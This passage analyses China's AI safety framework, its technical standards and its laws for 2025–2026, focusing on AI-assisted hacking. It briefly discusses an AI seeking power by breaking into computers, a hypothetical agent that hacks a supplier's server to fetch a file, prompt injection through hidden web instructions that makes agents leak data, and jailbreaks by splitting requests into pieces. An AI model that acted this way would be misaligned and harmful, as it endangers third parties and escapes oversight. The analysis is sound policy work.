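TC260 seems to have moved at least some of the ethical risks in version 1.0 into this new class and added new ones on labour, electricity, land and water. The passage that Jiang quotes on changing attitudes to employment, childbirth and education closely follows an entry among those earlier ethical risks. Jiang also discusses the risk of AI competing with humans for control as part of the new class.

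None of the derivative risks is about hacking, but the move matters because an AI that seeks resources or power might break into computers to get them. If TC260 placed this risk beside job losses and electricity demand, it separated the risk from the entry on cyberattacks and from the engineers who would deal with an attack. No account of version 2.0 mentions an entry on autonomous cyberattacks.

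### Advice for each stage

TC260 also reorganised its practical advice by stage of an AI system's life, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. Version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, service providers and users. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in version 2.0 and calls it an "instruction manual", whereas it calls version 1.0 a "declaration".

Several of these measures would help against some kinds of cyberattack. Before deployment, companies should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, which makes it harder for an outsider to hijack an agent through a tool it uses. During operation, they should keep logs, which a provider will need as evidence if it suspects a customer of hacking. Developers should also be able to return to an earlier version of a model, which helps if a new version behaves badly, but not once the new version's weights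 are public.

The most promising recommendation is probably "establishing an AI safety assessment system", which Sheehan and Singer pick out from the governance measures. Such a system could test how much AI helps attackers, a test that version 1.0 lacked. Sheehan and Singer caution that the science of this kind of measurement is still immature, in China and elsewhere. They don't report that TC260 asked for the assessments to measure hacking ability.

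### Five grades, three factors and one hard case

Version 2.0 adds a risk grading scheme, which version 1.0 lacked. It has five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC, the grade depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The grades are meant to match safety measures to the size of the risk.

Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and say that TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt it. They and SESEC report no numerical thresholds or formula for combining the factors.

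Suppose a company publishes the weights of a coding agent that can find security flaws in a large program and write fixes for them. Forty firms pay the company to run the agent for them, and 200,000 people download it. A bank uses it to check its own software, a student uses it for homework, and a criminal uses it to look for security flaws in hospital servers.

| Factor | Argument for a lower grade | Argument for a higher grade | Rule the grader would need |
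|---|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | The company offers it as a programming aid | Some users will search other people's systems for flaws | Whether to grade the intended use, the likely uses or the worst one |
| Level of intelligence | It is good at little besides programming | It finds flaws that skilled people have missed | Whether to measure general ability, independence or skill at hacking |
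| Scale | Forty firms are paying customers | There are 200,000 copies, and one user could attack thousands of victims | Whether to count customers, copies or possible victims |

Depending on whether they accept the arguments for a lower or a higher grade, graders could call the risk moderate, major or even extremely serious, and still claim to have applied the three factors faithfully. They would also have to decide how to combine the factors. If the highest factor determines the grade, nearly every strong coding model ends up near the top of the scale. If graders average the factors, they could rate a very capable agent with few users as harmless, even though a single user could attack a hospital with it.

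Scale is the most awkward factor to apply to cyberattacks. For many AI risks, it makes sense to measure scale by the number of users, since a biased recruitment tool does more damage when more employers adopt it. The damage from hacking depends much more on how many computers a single attacker can reach.

It is also unclear who would do the grading. The financial regulator could grade the bank's use of the agent, and an energy regulator could do the same for a power company. But publishing a model doesn't belong to any sector, and when a model is released there is no application to grade yet. The scheme works best for a known system in a known place and worst for open-weight models with general skills, which the preface gives as a reason for writing version 2.0. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, which might settle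 some of these questions.

On 22 September 2025, TC260 added another scale when it published guidelines for responding to AI incidents, with four levels of severity. As AI Safety in China explains, these levels depend on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. These criteria are more relevant to a hacked hospital than the number of people who use a model. However, the scale applies to incidents, and a company deciding whether to release a coding agent needs to judge the risk beforehand.

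### Diplomacy or domestic roadmap

Whether version 2.0 affects what Chinese companies do depends partly on whom TC260 was writing for. If the document is mainly meant to signal good intentions abroad, its vague countermeasures are unsurprising, because companies don't need to be able to follow them. If it is a plan for domestic rules, each risk it lists could become the subject of a future standard.

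There is decent evidence that version 2.0 had a diplomatic purpose. The framework states a link to the Global AI Governance Initiative, and Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 calls for countries to share information about AI threats. Geopolitechs points to its support for global rules through the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. China Daily cites a CNCERT official who spoke of governance across borders and of cooperation "under multilateral mechanisms".

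Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. They cite its domestic launch and the early plan for standards, and add that TC260 had since completed standards on labelling AI-generated content and quickly started work on the grading standard. They also note that China took a different proposal to the UN meetings that September, the "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing. In their view, the framework lets China lead by example abroad without preparing for any particular international agreement.

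Geopolitechs offers a political explanation that fits this reading. It suggests that after issuing rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding ones, and that yearly updates of the framework let it keep its influence in the meantime. It expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, a separate body that China had proposed, to represent the country on AI internationally.

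The commentaries by two Chinese experts that Jiang reports suggest that version 2.0 addresses both domestic and foreign audiences. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sees a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, in order to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. These aims are mostly domestic, and the commentary appeared on the CAC's own website. Hong emphasises the foreign audience more, saying that the rules on labelling and tracing AI content match American and European approaches and that China is offering the world its own solution for governing AI. But Hong also considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes, which would matter at home as well. Sheehan and Singer treat such expert commentaries as useful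 but imperfect guides to how China will apply the document. Wang's calls for further caution because the regulator published it.

The domestic reading is the stronger one, but the labelling standards support it less than they seem to. Sheehan and Singer use them to show that the framework leads to rules. A labelling standard was already open for public comment around the time version 1.0 came out, so the framework can't have started it. The call for help with a grading standard is better evidence, since TC260 issued it within days of publishing the scheme that the standard would formalise.

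Neither example is about hacking. Labels help people recognise synthetic content, which was already a priority of Chinese regulators, and a grading standard would cover cyberattacks only if its drafters chose to include them. Sharing threat information between countries, a diplomatic measure, may be the part of version 2.0 that best fits the way hackers work, because a criminal with a malicious model can attack hospitals in any country.

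## Technical standards issued after the framework, 2025–2026

Chinese companies can ignore a framework, but they may have to meet a standard before launching a product. In 2025 and 2026 the authorities published standards on labels for AI-generated content, generative AI services, training data, data annotation and connections between AI agents, and began work on several others. Only the labelling standard is mandatory. No requirement known so far obliges developers to stop people from using their models for hacking, or to measure how much the models would help them. Work on the four 2025 standards began before version 1.0 came out, so they did not originate from the framework.

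### TC260's plan of January 2025

TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System to explain how it meant to carry out version 1.0. The draft was open for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025. An annex matches the standards to the framework's classes of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) describes the plan's groups for foundational standards, management, key technologies, testing, and products and applications.

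SESEC counted 16 AI security documents that TC260 had already published (12 recommended standards, one technical document and three implementation guidelines) and eight more in development, including one mandatory standard. The total of 24 matches the number of current and future standards in the draft, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), so about two thirds of the plan was probably finished work. Since listing existing work doesn't take long, the speed with which the plan appeared, which impressed Sheehan and Singer, is less significant.

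The draft covered misuse for hacking, at least nominally. Concordia AI reports that it includes both approved and unfinished standards on "cyberattack misuse", without naming them. TC260 also planned new standards on loss of control, testing benchmarks, risk assessment and agents. One proposal was a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

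The plan appears to address cyberattack misuse better than the standards published afterwards do. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that TC260 put a general standard on AI services beside the framework's cyberattack entry in the annex. That standard would then count as addressing hacking even if none of its clauses did. Version 1.0's table has the same flaw, since it pairs hacking with a measure against tampering.

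### Labels on AI-generated content

The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 and sets the format of labels for AI-generated content, according to *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide from the American compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. People can see or hear explicit labels, while implicit labels are stored in a file's metadata. The duties apply to services that generate content with AI and platforms that distribute it.

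Labels might occasionally help against social engineering. For example, an attacker might send a bank employee a voice message in which the employee's manager seems to ask for a password. If the attacker made the recording with a compliant service and left the label in place, the employee or the messaging platform might notice the label. But an attacker with an open-weight voice model can produce the recording without one. Labelling malicious code would not stop it from running and doing damage.

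### What GB/T 45654 tests

The recommended standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, matters much more for misuse, because it specifies what providers should test. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public, whether through a chat window or a programming interface.

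Providers have to check their models for 31 risks. The standard's appendices list these risks in five groups and set a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks in the group | Questions per risk in the content test | Questions per risk in the refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods | 50 | 20 |
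| Discrimination | 9, including ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5, including intellectual property, trade secrets and unfair competition | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7, including health, defamation, privacy and personal information | 20 | None |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | 2: badly inaccurate answers and useless ones | 20 | None |

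As in TC260-003, the 31 listed risks do not include malware or any other help with hacking. A provider could use the 50 questions for the catch-all on unlawful content to test for ransomware requests, but it could also use them for other subjects, such as drug dealing. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions and the whole bank must contain 2,000, so the provider also chooses the subjects of the other 870 and could use them to test for hacking.

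The pass rates are unchanged from TC260-003. In the content test, at least 90 per cent of answers must be acceptable, so a model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. In the refusal test, the error rate must not exceed 5 per cent on either set of questions, and each set must contain at least 300.

Adding hacking questions to this bank would not measure cyberattack misuse, because the content test records only whether an answer contains something forbidden. It doesn't record whether the model can find an unknown flaw in a program, or whether it could help a beginner break into a network they could not have entered alone. A model could also refuse "write me a virus" and then write the same program for a user who asks for it in ten harmless-looking pieces.

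The rule on refusals leaves a further gap. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy information, and "all other questions shall be answered". If a user asks for a script that finds the open ports on a server, the model should presumably answer, because the request is not obviously extreme and network administrators need such scripts as much as intruders do. Answering is probably right for that one request, but the standard gives no guidance on what to do if the same user then asks how to break into the server.

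Providers must also tell users that repeated illegal input will lead to measures such as suspension, and must detect such input with keywords, classifiers or other means. This could stop a hacker with a commercial account, something version 1.0 had suggested doing through contracts. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, but it only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, so it may never flag a phishing gang whose input avoids politics and insults.

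The requirements on attacks against the model itself are much firmer. Providers must audit their code and development frameworks for vulnerabilities, check for backdoors, and monitor inputs for injection attacks and attempts to steal data. They must also keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, and fix flaws in models that run on users' devices.

### The missing sentence on malware

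GB/T 45654 is a national standard based on TC260-003, which did not have that rank. It omits the earlier document's one sentence on malware, which was its only mention of hacking misuse, and its caution about AI that deceives people or copies itself.

The timing shows that the omission was not a response to the framework. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the first draft of the national standard, from May 2024, already lacked the long-term risks. Geopolitechs noted that public comment on that draft closed on 22 July, seven weeks before TC260 released version 1.0 with its two entries on cyberattacks. The drafters did not restore the sentence in the seven months after that release.

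The explanation may be practical. Most of the national standard comes with an assessment method and an expected result, and an assessor has no way to check an instruction to "pay attention" to something. But the drafters wrote test questions for pornography and defamation, and could have done the same for malicious code. The reason may instead be the standard's focus. According to CSET's summary of the May 2024 draft, the standard addresses some cybersecurity problems but is mainly about content the Communist Party objects to.

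### Training data and annotation

In April 2025, China finalised two companion standards, both recommended, that cover the earlier stages of building a model. GB/T 45652 deals with training data. Its April 2024 draft, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), requires providers to record where each sample came from, protect the data with encryption and access controls, and identify content that falls into any of 29 risk categories, which are essentially the first four groups of GB/T 45654. By November 2025, CSET had not found a public copy of the final text, so the details may have changed.

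The draft treats code as a type of data, but its only requirement for code is that it come from several sources. Providers don't have to look for exploits in it. The draft also lacks the advice in version 1.0, which TC260 published five months later, to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The only attackers the draft addresses are people who steal or poison the data.

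GB/T 45674 covers annotation, which means labelling examples and model answers for a model to learn from. This is one of the stages at which a developer can teach a model to refuse requests for help with an attack, so a requirement about hacking would fit well here. In the annotation section of GB/T 45654, SAMR and SAC ask that the rules for "safety" annotation cover the 31 listed risks. Hacking is not on that list, and an assessor may treat even covering all 31 as optional.

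### How a recommended standard comes to bind

GB/T 45654 is voluntary, but in practice it binds much as TC260-003 did, through the filing required by the 2023 measures. The measures impose this legal duty on services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the standard determines what the duty involves. According to its introduction, GB/T 45654 is meant to support filing, registration and testing. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use it as a reference.

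This arrangement can make even non-binding text matter. The 90 per cent pass rate is in the main body of the standard, but the question counts and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". A company preparing a filing would be unwise to treat the appendix figures as optional.

The filing procedure also limits what the standard can do about hacking. A company that only publishes a model's weights, and offers no service to the public, does not have to file. For companies that do file, the procedure enforces the standard's tests, none of which covers cyberattacks. An official could still ask about cyberattacks informally.

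In the note introducing its translation of SAMR and SAC's standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. This doubt is plausible. For example, providers must have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after every "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important", and a company that releases a new model every few weeks has good reason to classify most updates as unimportant.

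Companies are unlikely to add a difficult test voluntarily if even the existing tests are weakly enforced. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the ecosystem around Shanghai's annual AI conference, found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and not as a research priority. It also found that regulators still focus on information security and content, and pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse. Some of its sources blamed American limits on chip exports, which they said leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. If laboratories mostly test for the risks listed in the standards, leaving a risk off the list matters a good deal.

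### The grading standard

The standard that most clearly developed from the framework is the one on grading. TC260 sought drafters for it soon after releasing version 2.0, and SESEC gives its title as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*.

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with a vice-chair from CNCERT. WG9 took over work that had mostly belonged to a group that also dealt with quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at WG9's first meeting. The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April were grading, the maturity of companies' AI security, human-like interactive services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Misuse of AI for hacking was not among them, although standards on agents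 or guardrails could include it. TC260 had not yet revised its 2025 plan to match version 2.0.

In January 2026 TC260 also circulated *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications. Two state banks helped draft it, as did data centres for health, education and emergency management. Their involvement suggests that TC260 wanted advice that each sector could adapt, an approach version 2.0 had proposed for grading. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that WG9 met again on 18 July and that standards in six areas were about to open for public comment.

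The grading standard had no publicly reported number or final text by December 2026 and was probably still a draft. Its title refers to applications, so it may not specify how to grade a general coding model that has no application yet.

### Agents and the tools they use

Chinese standards writers moved faster on agents, largely because of OpenClaw, an AI agent program that spread so quickly in China in early 2026 that several agencies issued warnings about it. The industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged some versions as risky on 5 February, and in March CNCERT warned of malicious plugins, agents that misread what users want, and web pages with hidden instructions that make an agent leak data. TC260 then drafted a practice guide and opened it for comment from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee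 opened consultation on cybersecurity standard practice* (2026). The guide covers how to install, configure, use and remove such agents safely, and how to choose a cloud provider. These measures protect the agent's owner, and they help victims of other people's agents only indirectly, by making agents harder to hijack for an attack.

TC260 followed with a 90-page study of agent security. It sorts 11 threats by agent function (perception, planning, memory and action) and proposes eight new standards. TC260 wanted to write six of them within one or two years, starting with a general security framework and including one on testing. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the study as focused on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. But the study also recommends limits on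 an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Those measures would help against autonomous cyberattacks, though TC260 seems to have proposed them for other reasons.

The first agent standards published were mostly about getting agents to work together. In June 2026 the market regulator announced a seven-part series on agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026. The prefix GB/Z marks guidance, which is weaker than even a recommended standard. Zhao (2026) explains in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* that the parts cover architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools. One aim is to make an agent's actions traceable. An investigator could then work out which company's agent had entered a hospital's server, but only if the agent had an identity code, which criminals will not give their agents.

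The industry ministry was working on standards for connecting agents to tools. According to Concordia AI, an industry standard was being drafted by spring 2026 on the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside software and data. In October, DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reported that the ministry had sought comments on its seventh batch of planned industry standards for the year, which includes security requirements for applications of MCP and basic requirements for agent interfaces. The MCP item may be a later stage of the project Concordia AI described, or a separate one. It would be voluntary, as industry standards are under the Standardization Law.

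Rules on agents' connections could help prevent hacking, because an agent can only attack systems it can reach. If a standard required each connection to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, an agent that went wrong would have fewer ways to break into a third party's server. The requirement would do less to stop a user who wants to attack someone, because that user sets the permissions.

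### A mandatory standard for agents

The most important project, a mandatory national standard called *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (plan number 20263116-Q-252), is still at an early stage. The Standardization Administration of China approved the plan for it in July 2026. Its *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) covers 29 mandatory standards and requires drafters to consult widely and keep strictly to schedule. The CAC is in charge of the agent standard, and China Mobile, CNCERT and an electronics standards institute lead the drafting.

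Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), which comes from a telecoms newspaper and is full of praise for China Mobile, describes a planned standard as the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. The standard will apply to agent products and services for the public and should turn broad safety principles into requirements that inspectors can test. Regulators could then use it to decide which products may enter the market. The dangers listed in the story are information leaks, loss of control over permissions, tool misuse, and agents that depart from what the user intended.

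That last danger is very close to an autonomous cyberattack. A test for it might ask an agent to repair a program that is missing a file, place the file on a supplier's poorly protected server, and check whether the agent breaks in to get it. If the drafters wrote such a test, China would have its first mandatory test for one kind of AI cyberattack.

Human misuse fits the four dangers less well. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network because its user told it to has not departed from the user's intention. "Misuse of tools" could cover this case, but it could also mean only that an agent uses its tools wrongly. The standard's focus on products for the public probably leaves out agents that a company runs internally and models that people download and build into agents themselves. As of July the standard was only a plan, and there was no sign by December that it had taken effect.

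The table gives the latest known position of each standard.

| Standard | Status | Who has to follow it | What it covers on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025, content labels | Mandatory, in force since 1 September 2025 | Services that generate or distribute AI content | Nothing directly; labels may expose some fake voices and images |
| GB/T 45654-2025, generative AI services | Recommended, in force since 1 November 2025 | In practice, providers that must file | Attacks on the provider's own model; no test for hacking help |
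| GB/T 45652-2025, training data | Recommended, final since April 2025 | Nobody directly; written for generative AI providers | Theft and poisoning of data, in the 2024 draft |
| GB/T 45674-2025, data annotation | Recommended, final since April 2025 | Nobody directly; written for generative AI providers | No known requirement on hacking |
| Grading of AI applications | Probably still a draft | Not settled | Not settled |
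| Practice guide on OpenClaw-type agents | Draft, comments closed 15 April 2026 | Nobody | Attacks on the agent and its owner |
| GB/Z 185-2026, agent interconnection | Guidance, published June 2026 | Nobody | Identity and tracing of agents |
| MCP application security | Planned industry standard, October 2026 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Probably access to tools and data |
| Basic security requirements for agents | Mandatory once issued; approved for drafting July 2026 | Providers of agents to the public | Misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention; no public tests yet |

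## Laws and regulations that bind in China, 2025–2026

Chinese standards barely mention hacking with AI, but existing Chinese law covers it. Breaking into a computer is the same offence with or without AI. Nobody may supply purpose-built hacking tools, and providers of public AI services must act against users they find breaking the law. These duties all depend on what someone did, intended or knew. A bill published in January 2026 would also base some duties on what a tool can do.

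### Attackers

Article 285 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to break into computer systems used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science. Breaking into other systems is a crime under this article only if the intruder also takes data or gains control and the case is serious. The maximum sentence is then seven years. Article 286 covers damage, such as deleting data, disabling a system or deliberately making and spreading a virus, and the worst cases carry more than five years. A criminal who locks a hospital's files with ransomware falls under Article 286, whether or not a chatbot wrote the ransomware.

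The Cybersecurity Law covers lesser cases. Article 29 of the amended law, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), bans intrusion, disruption and data theft in general terms. If the conduct is not a crime, the police can detain the offender for up to five days and add a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about US$7,000 to US$74,000). In more serious cases, the limits rise to fifteen days and a million yuan.

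The criminal offences require intent, so they apply much more readily to misuse than to autonomous attacks. If an agent breaks into a supplier's server to get a file it needs for a repair, and nobody intended this, prosecutors would struggle to charge either the user or the developer. Article 29 might still apply to the company that ran the agent, but under the Administrative Penalty Law a party that can prove it was not at fault is generally not punished. The company would have a decent argument if it had limited the agent's permissions and checked its logs, but not if it had given the agent all its passwords.

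### Suppliers, and tools "specifically used" for hacking

Article 29 also forbids anyone to provide "programs or tools specifically used" for such attacks. Another clause forbids giving technical support, payment services or other help to people the supplier knows are attacking networks. The third paragraph of Article 285 of the Criminal Law likewise bases liability on either the nature of the tool or the supplier's knowledge.

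China's highest court and highest prosecutor's office explained the first route in a 2011 interpretation. A tool qualifies if it can bypass or break through a system's protection to take data or gain control without authorisation, or if somebody designed it specially for those purposes. The threshold for prosecution is low. Supplying such a tool 20 times or earning 5,000 yuan from it is enough.

This test fits a password-stealing program much better than a general-purpose model. The best argument for including the model is that the 2011 wording is based on function, and an agent that can find a flaw in a server, write an exploit and copy out the database can plainly break through protection and take data. But the statute also contains the word "specifically", and most people use such an agent to write and fix ordinary software. If the ability to break in were enough, many of the tools that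 professional security testers use would be illegal too. A Chinese court would probably not treat a general coding model as an intrusion tool, although nothing in the statute rules it out.

Version 2.0 of the framework warned about criminals who retrain open-weight models into "malicious models". Someone who retrains such a model on attack code and sells subscriptions to 20 hackers has supplied a tool designed for intrusion. Current law already covers that sale. The developer of the original model has done nothing comparable.

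That developer could still be liable under Article 29, which concerns suppliers who know that others are carrying out attacks. Anyone who publishes the weights of a strong coding model knows that some of the people who download it will be criminals, but this general awareness is probably not enough. Under a 2019 interpretation of a related offence, assisting online crime, courts may presume knowledge when a supplier carries on after a warning from the authorities, or fails in its legal duties after receiving a report. A provider that ignores a hospital's complaint about one of its customers is therefore in a much worse position than one that never received a complaint.

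### Providers of AI services

The CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, contain the closest thing to a general duty against misuse. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must respond, for example by warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the service. It must also keep records and report to the relevant authorities. The article doesn't name hacking but covers it, because hacking is illegal.

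Version 1.0 of the framework was weaker than existing law on misuse. TC260 advised providers to reserve the right in their contracts to end a service when they detect misuse. For more than a year, the law had already required providers of services to the public to act in such cases.

The duty still has large gaps. It begins when the provider discovers the misuse, and the article sets no deadline for reporting it. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that only publishes a model's weights or one that runs an agent for its own staff.

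The Cybersecurity Law applies more widely because it binds "network operators", which include anyone who provides services over a network. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a 14-article amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. It added an article on AI, raised fines and extended the law to more conduct abroad.

Article 20, the new article on AI, covers what the state does and imposes no obligations on companies. Under it, the state supports research on algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". Its second paragraph supports the use of AI to defend networks. The article doesn't mention attacks that use AI, and none of the penalties in Articles 61 to 69 refers to it. It is probably most useful as a legal basis that the CAC can cite when it writes more specific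 rules.

The new fines matter more. They apply to older duties, most of which concern a company's defence of its own systems.

| Breach | First penalty | After refusal to correct, or harm | Severe consequences | Exceptionally severe consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator fails to protect its network or to handle and report incidents | Warning, possibly 10,000–50,000 yuan | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan | 2–10 million yuan |
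| Provider installs malicious programs, or fails to fix or report flaws in its product or service | Warning | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan | 2–10 million yuan |
| Organisation attacks networks, supplies intrusion tools or knowingly helps attackers, where this is not a crime | 100,000–1 million yuan, and any illegal gains | No separate level | No separate level | No separate level |

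"Severe" means, for example, a large data leak or the partial failure of critical infrastructure, and "exceptionally severe" means that the infrastructure lost its main functions. The 2016 text capped fines for failing to protect a network at 100,000 yuan for ordinary operators and 1 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure. Under the new scale, a power company that defends itself badly can face a fine ten times as large as a firm that knowingly helps the attackers, though serious help is also a crime that can lead to prison.

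Article 24 could also apply to an AI company when the fault is in its own model. It requires providers that discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in a network product or service to remedy them immediately and promptly tell users and the authorities. A leak of customers' conversations would clearly qualify. A jailbreak that lets users obtain working malware but exposes nobody's data qualifies less clearly. The words "other risks" are broad enough to cover it, but the rest of the article is about products that endanger their own users, and this jailbreak endangers other people.

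### Reporting incidents within hours

Article 27 requires operators to report cybersecurity incidents "in accordance with regulations", and the CAC's incident-reporting measures have set the deadlines since 1 November 2025. DLA Piper's *China* (2025) describes an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has a negative effect on the nation, society and economy. Cyberattacks, software defects and natural disasters all count. The definition does not distinguish between attacks by people and attacks by AI agents, so an autonomous attack is reportable even when nobody can be charged for it.

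The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, available in full from CBL Translations, set three deadlines for a first report. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report to the cyberspace authorities and the police. Central government bodies and their affiliates have two hours, and everyone else has four. The report should include any leads on the attacker, the method and the flaws exploited. If the causes are still unknown, the first report can be short, with the rest due within 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the end of the incident.

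These deadlines apply only to the top three of four severity levels. The CAC's draft *网络安全事件分级指南* (2023), a grading guide attached to an earlier version of the measures, gives an idea of the scale, although the final figures may differ. In the draft, an incident belongs at the highest level if it:

- stops critical infrastructure altogether for six hours, or its main functions for 24
- cuts off water, power, heating or transport for more than 10 million people
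- exposes personal information on more than 100 million people
- causes direct losses of 100 million yuan or more.

Like the severity scale in TC260's own guidelines on AI incidents, this one grades harm that has already happened.

### Flaws that an AI finds

Separate provisions, issued in 2021 by three regulators including the CAC, cover newly discovered software flaws. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the industry ministry. Outside researchers are encouraged but not required to tell the maker. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless they have first consulted the maker and reported to the ministries. They also may not share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

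These rules apply however the flaw was found. If a Chinese company's coding agent finds a flaw in a popular database program, the company is in the same position as an outside researcher. It can tell the database's maker, which then has two days to report the flaw to the ministry, but it can't share the details with a foreign safety institute that wants to check how good the agent is.

The provisions suit a world in which finding a serious flaw takes a skilled person weeks, and they were probably not designed for the number of flaws an AI agent could find. If an agent found 500 in a month, makers would face 500 two-day deadlines, and the ministry would know of many unfixed flaws. The provisions also restrict only what people do with a flaw, so they don't require a developer to tell anyone when its model suddenly becomes much better at finding flaws.

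### A worked case

Suppose a chatbot company in Hangzhou learns from its logs that a customer used its model to break into a furniture maker's network and steal a list of buyers. The service is open to the public, and the chatbot company's own systems are undamaged.

| What the chatbot company must do | By when | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Act against the user, for example by suspending the account | No deadline, but continuing to serve a known attacker may be unlawful assistance | 2023 measures, Article 14; Cybersecurity Law, Article 29 |
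| Keep records of the case | From discovery; network logs for at least six months in any event | 2023 measures, Article 14; Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 |
| Report the user to the relevant authorities | No deadline | 2023 measures, Article 14 |
| Help the police and security agencies | When they lawfully ask | Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 |
| File an incident report | Four hours, but only if its own network suffered a reportable incident | Incident-reporting measures |

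The last row doesn't apply here because the harmed network belongs to the furniture maker. If the theft is serious enough, the furniture maker has four hours to report it to the provincial cyberspace authority. If the victim were a power grid, the limit would be one hour.

The incident measures might put more pressure on the chatbot company because they require operators to "immediately report possible crimes to a law enforcement agency", in CBL Translations' wording. Read alone, this would cover any crime an operator comes across. But it appears in a section about operators reviewing incidents on their own networks, so the more natural reading is that it covers only crimes connected to those incidents. A cautious company would report other possible crimes to the police as well.

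The furniture maker has four hours to report the incident, starting when it becomes aware of it. The chatbot company may know about the break-in days earlier, but none of the provisions in the table sets it a deadline or obliges it to warn the furniture maker.

If the customer had used a downloaded open-weight model instead, its developer would have had no account to suspend and nothing to report.

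### The cybercrime bill

A draft law on cybercrime would close part of this gap. The Ministry of Public Security released it on 31 January 2026 and accepted comments until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. Most of the 68 articles in the ministry's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026) are about fraud, fake accounts, illegal payments and real-name registration, but it also has a clause on AI and malicious code.

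Under Article 42, AI service providers would have to monitor for, prevent, block and deal with users committing crimes through their services or generating malicious code in bulk. They would also have to keep records and report to the police or other authorities. The Hangzhou company would then need a way to look for the intruder, instead of waiting to discover the intrusion by chance. Without one, it could face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its licence in a serious case.

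The word "bulk" limits the clause somewhat. A skilled attacker needs only one good exploit, so a provider that watches for accounts producing hundreds of malicious files would miss that attacker. The general reference to crimes should still cover the attacker, but the provider would have to recognise the crime from the conversation.

The same article would require network operators to assess the risk of criminal use when they launch new technology. This is the closest any Chinese bill comes to requiring a test of a model's hacking ability before release. A provider could comply by having testers measure how far the model gets into a realistic network, or by writing a short memo. Article 34 leaves the details of such duties to laws, regulations and mandatory national standards. The police ministry would help write those standards, which would involve an agency more interested in hackers than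 most drafters of the existing AI standards seem to have been.

Critics' objections to the bill have little to do with AI. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) calls the bill's provisions sweeping and a significant threat to human rights, citing vague offences, stricter real-name rules and reach beyond China's borders. Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, argues that the bill would outlaw privacy tools for what they do, regardless of the user's intent, and would nationalise the discovery of software flaws.

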